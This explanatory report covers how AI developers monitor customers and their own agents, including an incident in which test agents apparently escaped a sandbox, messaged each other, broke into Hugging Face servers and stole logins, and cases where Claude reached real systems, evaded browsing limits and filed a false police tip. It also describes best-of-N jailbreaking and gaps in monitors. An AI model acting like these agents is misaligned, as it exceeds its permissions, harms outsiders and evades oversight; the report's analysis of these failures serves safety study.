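OpenAI has also been developing a tool for detecting misuse, Private Safety Processing, which Help Net Security describes in *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The tool looks for patterns across related interactions while restricting employees' access to the content. It was designed with business customers in mind, including those whose data OpenAI doesn't keep. Anthropic excludes some customers with similar agreements from Clio.

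## Customers whose use the developer does not see

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer some business customers contracts that limit what data the provider keeps, so how much of a conversation anyone can review depends partly on the customer's contract.

The strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs. A screening classifier can still score each request as it arrives, but reviewers can't reread the conversations afterwards or draw a random sample of them to audit. If the developer later learns of a new kind of harm, it can't check whether these customers had already encountered it.

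### What each contract lets the company keep

Personal accounts leave the fullest record. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describe similar retention policies, under which the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then normally erases its copy within 30 days. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for breaking its usage rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

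Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and OpenAI's API terms both set a normal limit of 30 days on storing customers' data. Both companies grant zero retention to customers they approve, with some exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse because the law requires it to report them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

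When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it refused zero retention for the new model and Mythos 5, a restricted version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' storage wherever customers buy access, including from cloud companies. One reason it gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under zero retention, so it could notice a burst of flags, but it could not reread the requests to find the one that the classifier had passed as harmless.

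Automated screening can continue on every account in the table below, so the accounts differ mainly in what the company stores and who may read it.

| Account | What the company keeps | Who may read a flagged case | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Claude or ChatGPT | Chats until deletion, then up to 30 days | The developer's staff | Undated |
| Claude or OpenAI API, standard | Requests and answers, normally for up to 30 days | The developer's staff | Undated |
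| OpenAI API, zero retention | Nothing except suspect images | OpenAI's staff, for those images only | 19 August 2026 |
| Claude Fable from Anthropic | Everything for 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable through Amazon's cloud | Everything for up to 30 days | Amazon's staff, not Anthropic's | Undated; covers a November 2026 model |
| Most Gemini models through Google Cloud, online terms | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Google's staff | Undated |
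| The same models under a Google master agreement | No prompts for abuse monitoring, by default | Nobody at Google, by default | Undated |
| OpenAI models through Microsoft | A sample, if usage suggests abuse | Microsoft's staff, not OpenAI's | 3 October 2025 |
| The same models with modified monitoring | Nothing for abuse monitoring | Nobody | 3 October 2025 |

Different people can therefore read a flagged request to Claude Fable, depending on where the customer bought access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, at first required customers to let it share their data with Anthropic. AWS's current *Data retention* states that AWS shares none and does the human review itself. Google Cloud still requires Fable 5 customers to allow sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic writes that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the data there, but the terms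 don't specify whether Anthropic's staff can read it. If an attacker spreads work across several cloud companies, each may see only part of the pattern.

Government contracts can have different terms. In its public statement on a contract with the US Department of War, OpenAI writes that it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop" and retains control of its own safeguards. The phrase "in the loop" could mean that these employees read flagged requests, or only that they advise the department.

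### Why customers ask for exemptions

Some customers can't legally let an AI company read their data. An American hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier may handle patients' records. InfoQ (2026) quoted a customer with health data who had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and so could not legally share the data under the June rule. This objection became much weaker once AWS stopped sharing.

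Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold unpublished financial information and drug companies hold safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes rules that tightly limit who may see this material, and notes that these companies already have trained and cleared staff. Storage alone can create a lot of work, because a company may have to tell all its clients about a new supplier and change its contracts with them. Software companies worry about rivals seeing their source code.

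Data protection law adds to the difficulty. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because 30-day storage conflicted with privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation requires a legal basis for holding personal data and limits how long anyone may hold it, so a cautious company might well refuse 30-day storage even though the regulation doesn't forbid it.

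National security is probably the strongest reason to keep a customer's use hidden from the developer. A reviewer without a security clearance can't read classified plans, and a copy of them on a developer's servers would attract spies.

These are good reasons to limit who reads the data, but most are weaker reasons to keep no record at all. A hospital could store its own conversations for 30 days without showing them to anyone new. OpenAI previewed a system like this on 19 August 2026, and by 2 September Anthropic had announced its own. Commercial pressure clearly played a part. Willing reported that Anthropic's June rule had led even Microsoft to restrict its employees' use of Fable 5. Despite Willing's headline, Anthropic kept the rule as its default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, but only until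 the new system is ready.

### What takes the place of review

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing tool looks for misuse across related requests. The records it checks are either in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the tool finds a suspicious pattern, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how severe it seems. OpenAI can restrict the customer on that basis, and the customer can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

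Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets customers keep the records. Its software checks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. The alerts go to the customer's own staff, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review them.

This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank that learns of a stolen login has good reason to act quickly, and its security team will know better than Anthropic what normal activity looks like. But the system works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the debt collector from the earlier example used it, any alert about its threatening bot would go to the debt collector. There might be no alert, because threats to debtors are quite different from the examples of misuse that Anthropic gives.

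Developers try to deal with this by vetting customers beforehand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft require approval for an exemption, and AWS decides case by case with the model's developer. OpenAI also asks customers to accept "additional requirements", which its API terms do not specify. Google exempts customers with a master agreement by default, presumably more because of their size and bargaining power than because of how safely they use AI. Vetting also happens before most of the use it is meant to cover, so a respectable company can pass and later hire a fraudster or build a careless product that harms its users.

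Contracts partly make up for this lack of visibility. OpenAI makes exempt customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules, and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe harm, and its staff may then read flagged content. But it must first tell the customer in writing, so a guilty customer is warned before OpenAI starts keeping records.

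Some of these substitutes are much easier to check than others. A large bank has regulators who can inspect its records and punish it for ignoring alerts, as they did with U.S. Bank, while a small software company probably has no comparable regulator. The developer can count alerts, but without the conversations it can't tell which were false or how many cases its software missed. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

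Two of the current terms would allow something like a random audit. AWS may review any request to the Claude Fable models, flagged or not. Under OpenAI's Private Retention option, its software may examine a sample of requests as well as the flagged ones, but staff can't read either unless the law requires it. If OpenAI draws that sample at random, it could estimate how much its screening misses with little loss of privacy, although the estimate would be only as accurate as the software.

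Developers could also open test accounts with the same exemptions, send staged misuse through them and count the alerts. That would measure false negatives without exposing any customer's data, though only for harms on the list.

### Claude in the Maven system

A military at war is the hardest customer to check. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI targeting system from the data company Palantir. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike that day hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

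Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

It is not publicly clear how much of this work Anthropic could see. The company may have had no access to the records, or it may have seen some requests without being able to connect them to a particular strike, since a request to summarise reports need not include the summary's purpose. OpenAI, a competitor, argues that its own contract has better safeguards than Anthropic's original one, but this doesn't establish what Anthropic could see. Whatever the explanation, the head of Anthropic could not tell the public whether its model had been involved in one of the war's deadliest incidents.

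The cause of the strike is also unsettled. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation that also lists staffing cuts as a cause. The headline is misleading because AI is only one of several causes in that reporting. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). None of this establishes that Claude contributed to the strike.

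The Pentagon could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the findings of its investigation into the strike, but it had not done so by 26 November. It began the independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for the results on 13 July. In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold them until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

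Even with access to every transcript, a developer might not have spotted a mistake of the kind officials describe. Suppose an analyst gives a model an old list of military buildings, one of which has since become a clinic. The model could summarise the list perfectly, and a reviewer who saw only the conversation would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer would also need recent images of the building, which perhaps only the military has. It therefore makes sense for the military to do this review itself, but if it keeps the results secret, neither the public nor other developers can learn from them.

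### When someone else uses the account

Exempting trusted customers and blocking suspect ones both depend on knowing who is using an account. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

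A reseller can pass an identity check with genuine documents, then charge strangers to send requests through the account. The developer has correctly verified one person but knows nothing about the hundreds of others using the account. Closing it cuts them all off, but the reseller can recruit someone else with genuine documents and open another.

Stolen logins are a greater problem for exemptions. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved the theft of business customers' credentials. A thief who steals a login from a company with zero retention also gets the company's good reputation and its exemption from review. Accurate vetting of the company does not prevent this, because the developer never vetted the thief.

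A developer can still look for unusual behaviour, such as an accountancy firm that starts probing foreign networks at night, or heavy traffic like that of the resellers Clio helped to find. But this search needs records from many requests, and zero retention removes most of them. Identity checks therefore matter most on exempt accounts, where a developer is least likely to notice that a check has failed.

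The new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic should help, because they look across many requests and can alert the company whose login is missing. They will do less about a customer that knowingly resells its own access, which can ignore the alerts. OpenAI would at least learn the type and severity of the activity and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a similar signal to its own staff.

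Better identity checks would still be useful, because they raise the price of resold access and give investigators a name to start from. They can't do much about attackers who run open models on their own computers, because those attackers don't need an account. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For attacks like these, the victims' own defences probably matter more than developers' identity checks.

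## OpenAI's internal monitoring and the Hugging Face incident

AI developers also use their own models as agents that write code, run experiments and take tests on the company's computers, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Customer contracts don't stop the developer from reading records of this work, and most tests contain no private conversations. But automated review takes computing power, so a developer still has to choose which work to monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during tests that OpenAI had left out of its monitoring.

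### What OpenAI monitored before July 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it watched the coding agents its employees use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that a version of GPT-5.4 read each session after it ended, including the agent's chain of thought, and sent suspicious cases to people. The model looked for actions that conflicted with what the employee wanted or with the company's security rules.

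Blockchain News put the coverage at more than 99.9% of this traffic, while OpenAI later wrote more cautiously of "a significant majority" of coding use. By both accounts, OpenAI monitored most of its coding agents' work, but the percentage doesn't include anything else its models were doing.

OpenAI has said that it focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered highest risk and did not monitor all training or inference (the running of a trained model) that involved tools. Its technical report on the July incident describes, more specifically, a historical focus on coding rather than on research, which includes training and testing new models.

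METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when testing began. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that, before the incident, it had monitored "many" of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Both could be true if OpenAI used a separate system for training, or if monitoring had lapsed before METR began testing. METR's finding is more consistent with the technical report.

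### The break-in

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which agents try to exploit software flaws while working in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI was testing several models, and a research model it never meant to release caused most of the trouble.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and left messages for one another on an internal server, although they were supposed to work alone. They reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

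Hugging Face recognised the break-in first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later the staff found that the agents held login details stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

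### How an estimate of risk can mislead

Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model can badly distort a ranking, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a developer can monitor either its coding agents or its hacking tests, but not both. It thinks the coding agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $10,000. An escape from the hacking tests would cost $100 million, but the developer trusts its sandbox and puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. It therefore monitors the coding agents. If the model is better at hacking than the developer thinks, and the real chance of escape is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from the unmonitored tests is $100,000, ten times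 the expected loss from the coding agents.

Hacking tests are especially prone to this error because their place in the ranking depends on how well the model can hack, which the developer is running the tests to find out.

Leaving a workload unmonitored also makes the estimate harder to correct. The monitor will show if coding agents behave worse than expected, but agents in an unmonitored test can misbehave for weeks without anyone revising their expectations. At OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, two months before the break-in.

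A random audit of the low-ranked work could have helped. If one run in 1,000 had involved such messages, a sample of 3,000 runs would very probably have included at least one.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of its safeguards. According to its first statement on the incident, it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. This justifies removing controls that block the model, but not monitors that only alert staff, because those would have barely changed the scores.

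### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had ordinary security tools on its research computers, and its staff saw parts of the problem three times. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had disabled the internal server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise how important the agents' messages were.

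Incomplete monitoring was therefore only part of the failure. OpenAI had records of the activity, and people had examined some of them, but nobody connected the records or thought the activity serious enough to end the test.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents were frank in their chain of thought. One described its use of a leaked Hugging Face login as "arguably unauthorized". However, OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch something unfamiliar. An earlier alert would also have been useless if staff had treated it as they treated the one on 27 June.

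### What OpenAI monitors now

In August OpenAI introduced a rule based on how capable a model is and what kind of work it is doing. Part of the rule took effect on 7 August, the day of OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

| Work inside OpenAI | Before the incident | Under the August rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' coding agents | Mostly monitored | Monitored |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Disputed | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
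| Evaluations with tools | Not monitored in the July tests | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Any other use of tools by Astra-class models | No specific rule | Required |
| Training and tests of weaker models | No specific rule | Not required |
| Work without tools | No specific rule | Not required |

The technical report sets a broader goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools. In October OpenAI described full coverage of reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That capability threshold is higher than Sol, but OpenAI may still apply the August rule.

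The monitoring starts with small classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), another model then reviews suspicious activity, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond. The slower and more expensive layers presumably handle only a small part of the traffic.

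Even so, Constantin estimates the extra computing at roughly 20%. If OpenAI's computers could previously complete 120 training runs, they can now complete 100 in the same time. That is a large slowdown for a company racing its competitors, which helps explain why OpenAI exempts weaker models. The exemption still depends on judging a model's ability correctly. But the threshold is low enough to leave some room for error, and the research model behind the break-in, comparable in scale to Sol, would probably now exceed it.

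OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to on-call staff, day or night. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This may be the most valuable change, because staff would have to show that it was safe to continue. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

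Software can do a lot in an hour, however. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's login details with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential data from its servers. An alert at that point would have come too late to prevent the theft. The system has to catch earlier signs, such as the agents regaining internet access three days before.

Anthropic responds faster, but to a narrower set of actions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves much less time for damage, but a false alarm ruins a legitimate test, so the approach is practical only for behaviour that the developer can define quite precisely.

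### From a list of workloads to a list of violations

OpenAI has shortened the list of work it doesn't monitor, but its monitors still look for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The technical report names deception, cheating, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), data theft, evasion of security measures, sabotage and destructive behaviour.

These categories are broad, and a model that reads another model's reasoning can recognise a form of cheating that nobody has described to it. The categories would have covered most of what happened in July, but they fit the start of the incident less well. In its message of 12 May, the agent asked others to upload a missing file if they found it. A monitor looking for theft or sabotage might reasonably have judged this harmless, although it began the communication that later made the break-in possible.

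OpenAI is adding unauthorised coordination between agents to the behaviours that staff must escalate. That should help if the same problem recurs, but the company warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one", so it plans audits for misbehaviour that its existing tests and scoring systems don't capture. Its October account includes audits of current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats adversarial auditing separately from tests for known risks.

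These audits can reveal more if they include a random sample of unflagged activity and if the auditors look beyond the named violations.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test transcripts. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

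In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing set in August while collecting records to share with METR. The set contained a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic was able to search nearly everything, but did so only after outsiders had helped it make two discoveries.

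On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, used link shorteners to evade limits on its browsing, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

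One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. It wrote in the form that it might have information about a killing and recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

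Anthropic could quote the model's exact words, so it had a record of the tip. What led anyone to read that record is less certain. The search of 481 million transcripts plausibly did, because it covered tests unrelated to hacking and looked for web addresses. Its finding that no other case was as serious as the first four is also consistent with there being milder ones.

| Incident | Date | What led the developer to it | Delay |
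|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | A security alert at OpenAI | 9 days from the first intrusion |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | Collecting records for METR | About 7 months |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | Uncertain, perhaps the wider search | Up to 81 days |

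The false tip would be hard for either company's new monitoring to catch. Anthropic's August classifier checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, but Haiku was supposed to be on the web. OpenAI's rule would probably not cover such a small model. Its monitors also might not flag an invented story on a stranger's website as deception if they mainly check for attempts to deceive the company or its users.

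The instructions for the test had a similar gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which Claude was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Adding that rule would be easy, but Claude could still bother strangers online in many other ways.

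Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Without access, a model can't harm outsiders through their websites, even in ways no one anticipated. But Anthropic can also learn less about how its models behave on the real web, where its customers will use them.

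## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the threshold for telling the police

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw warnings but did not think them serious enough to stop the tests. A year earlier, they had made a similar judgement about a ChatGPT user. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the user's account for possible violence. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. About eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada.

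Violence was on OpenAI's watchlist, the screening caught the account, and a person reviewed it. But the case did not meet the threshold for a referral, which is a developer's report of a user to the police without a prior legal demand.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

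On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. Police said about 25 people were injured, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

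OpenAI said it had considered a referral to the police and decided against it, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. Company sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police after chats about gun violence over several days, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. OpenAI has not confirmed all of this, and O'Leary's letter mentions neither the debate nor what the user wrote.

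Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. OpenAI's letter doesn't support this, but it doesn't rule it out, because the attacker had a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the police had named her (The Canadian Press, 2026). O'Leary does not describe what the account contained.

### How a referral rule works

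A reviewer deciding whether to report a user can look for signs that the user intends to hurt someone, has a target, has the means, and will act soon. The reviewer also has to judge whether the threat is credible, because novelists and angry teenagers write about killing as well.

A company can make one of these signs compulsory, so that reviewers report a user only if an attack seems imminent, or it can weigh the signs together, so that strong evidence of intent and means makes up for the lack of a date. In the invented example below, a user writes to a chatbot over four months. The weighing rule gives two points for each sign and requires six for a referral.

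| Week | New sign | Rule that requires imminence | Weighing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes wanting to shoot people | No referral | 2 points |
| 5 | Names a former school | No referral | 4 points |
| 10 | Writes about getting a rifle | No referral | 6 points, referral |
| 16 | Writes that it will happen tomorrow | Referral | 8 points |

The police have six weeks to act under the weighing rule and one day under the imminence rule. But if the company bans the user in week 1, it makes no referral under either rule, because it never sees the later signs.

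Something similar may have happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's reviewers may have applied their rule correctly. The ban then ended the conversations in which she might have mentioned a weapon or a date. Waiting until a threat is imminent makes sense only if someone keeps watching the user, which after a ban depends on recognising their next account. OpenAI had a system for detecting such accounts, but it missed the one she opened.

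A decision to ban a violent user may therefore be the company's last chance to tell the police. Reviewers could reasonably use a lower threshold for reporting that user than for one whose messages they will continue to see.

There are still good reasons to require that a threat be imminent. Most people who write something violent in week 1 will never act on it, and predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. A serious breach of privacy is also easier to justify when the threat is immediate, because there is no time to try anything less intrusive. And reviewers have less room for prejudice when they judge whether someone is about to attack than when they judge whether someone seems dangerous.

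It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have received a report about someone with no known plan, eight months before the attack. They might have found weapons or got help for her, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI had said publicly that it could report someone if a human reviewer judged them an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. By February 2026 OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary explained that a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

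OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI does not list those criteria or explain how it weighs them.

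OpenAI now requires less evidence that a risk is imminent, but the risk must still be "imminent and credible". Its reviewers must interpret "imminent" quite loosely if they would report a user who waited eight months before acting. That could help with threats that build slowly, but it also makes the rule harder for users to predict.

The claim that OpenAI would now report the account is also hard to evaluate, because the people who made it knew about the murders. A fairer test would be to mix the account's file with others from the same month, remove the names and give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. The court in the chicken price-fixing case required a similar blind check of documents.

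O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun to revise its criteria before the attack. It could have applied the revised criteria to the accounts it had already banned for violence, which were far fewer than all the conversations on ChatGPT. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Changing a threshold only for new cases leaves earlier mistakes uncorrected, and OpenAI may still have been able to correct one of them in this case.

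Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February, and the government threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show they had adequate safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence.

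A police contact speeds up a referral once the company has decided to make one, so it would not have changed the decision in June 2025. Better detection of returning users might have helped, if the second account contained anything worrying. OpenAI still chooses whether to make a referral, whereas some laws require companies to send incident reports to regulators.

In April Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI's post of 28 April for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

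### What 200 referrals can and can't show

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters or for arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals or whether those referrals prevented any violence.

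They also can't tell how selective OpenAI was. Its staff reported about one in five cases if they reviewed 1,000, but about one in 500 if they reviewed 100,000. Even knowing how many cases were reviewed wouldn't reveal how many dangerous people the reviewers decided not to report, which was the failure in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI could estimate this by having a second team reread a random sample of the cases that reviewers closed without a referral. It could also check whether people charged with attacks had accounts it had banned, and publish how many did.

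OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

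If the allegations are true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But judging by the dates, his detention began around 20 June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

OpenAI already publishes regular figures for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for users' data, which differ from referrals because the authorities initiate them. Reports of violence are harder to interpret than reports of illegal images. Possessing an illegal image can itself be a crime, but a reviewer who reads a violent message usually has to predict what its writer will do.

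OpenAI plans to publish the first of its half-yearly reports on community safety in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data", but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement did not give the number of banned accounts or define the warning signs OpenAI looks for. The report will be much more useful if it includes the number of cases reviewed and what happened after each referral.

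### The Florida arrest

A referral can lead to an arrest within days. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office, and early the next morning she allegedly told it that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and human reviewers reported them to the police, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". By 30 September she faced a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

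The alleged messages named a target, a weapon and a time, so Anthropic might well have reported them under a strict rule too. It is hard to blame the reviewers, who could not tell from the messages alone whether she planned an attack or was venting in what she thought was private. With a lower threshold, companies would report many more people on weaker evidence than this.

As an invented example, suppose a company reviews 100,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and 20 of them belong to people who will carry out an attack. A strict rule that reports a quarter of the future attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would report 5 attackers and about 100 other people. A looser rule that reports 80% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else would report 16 attackers and about 2,000 other people.

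| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other users reported | About 100 | About 2,000 |
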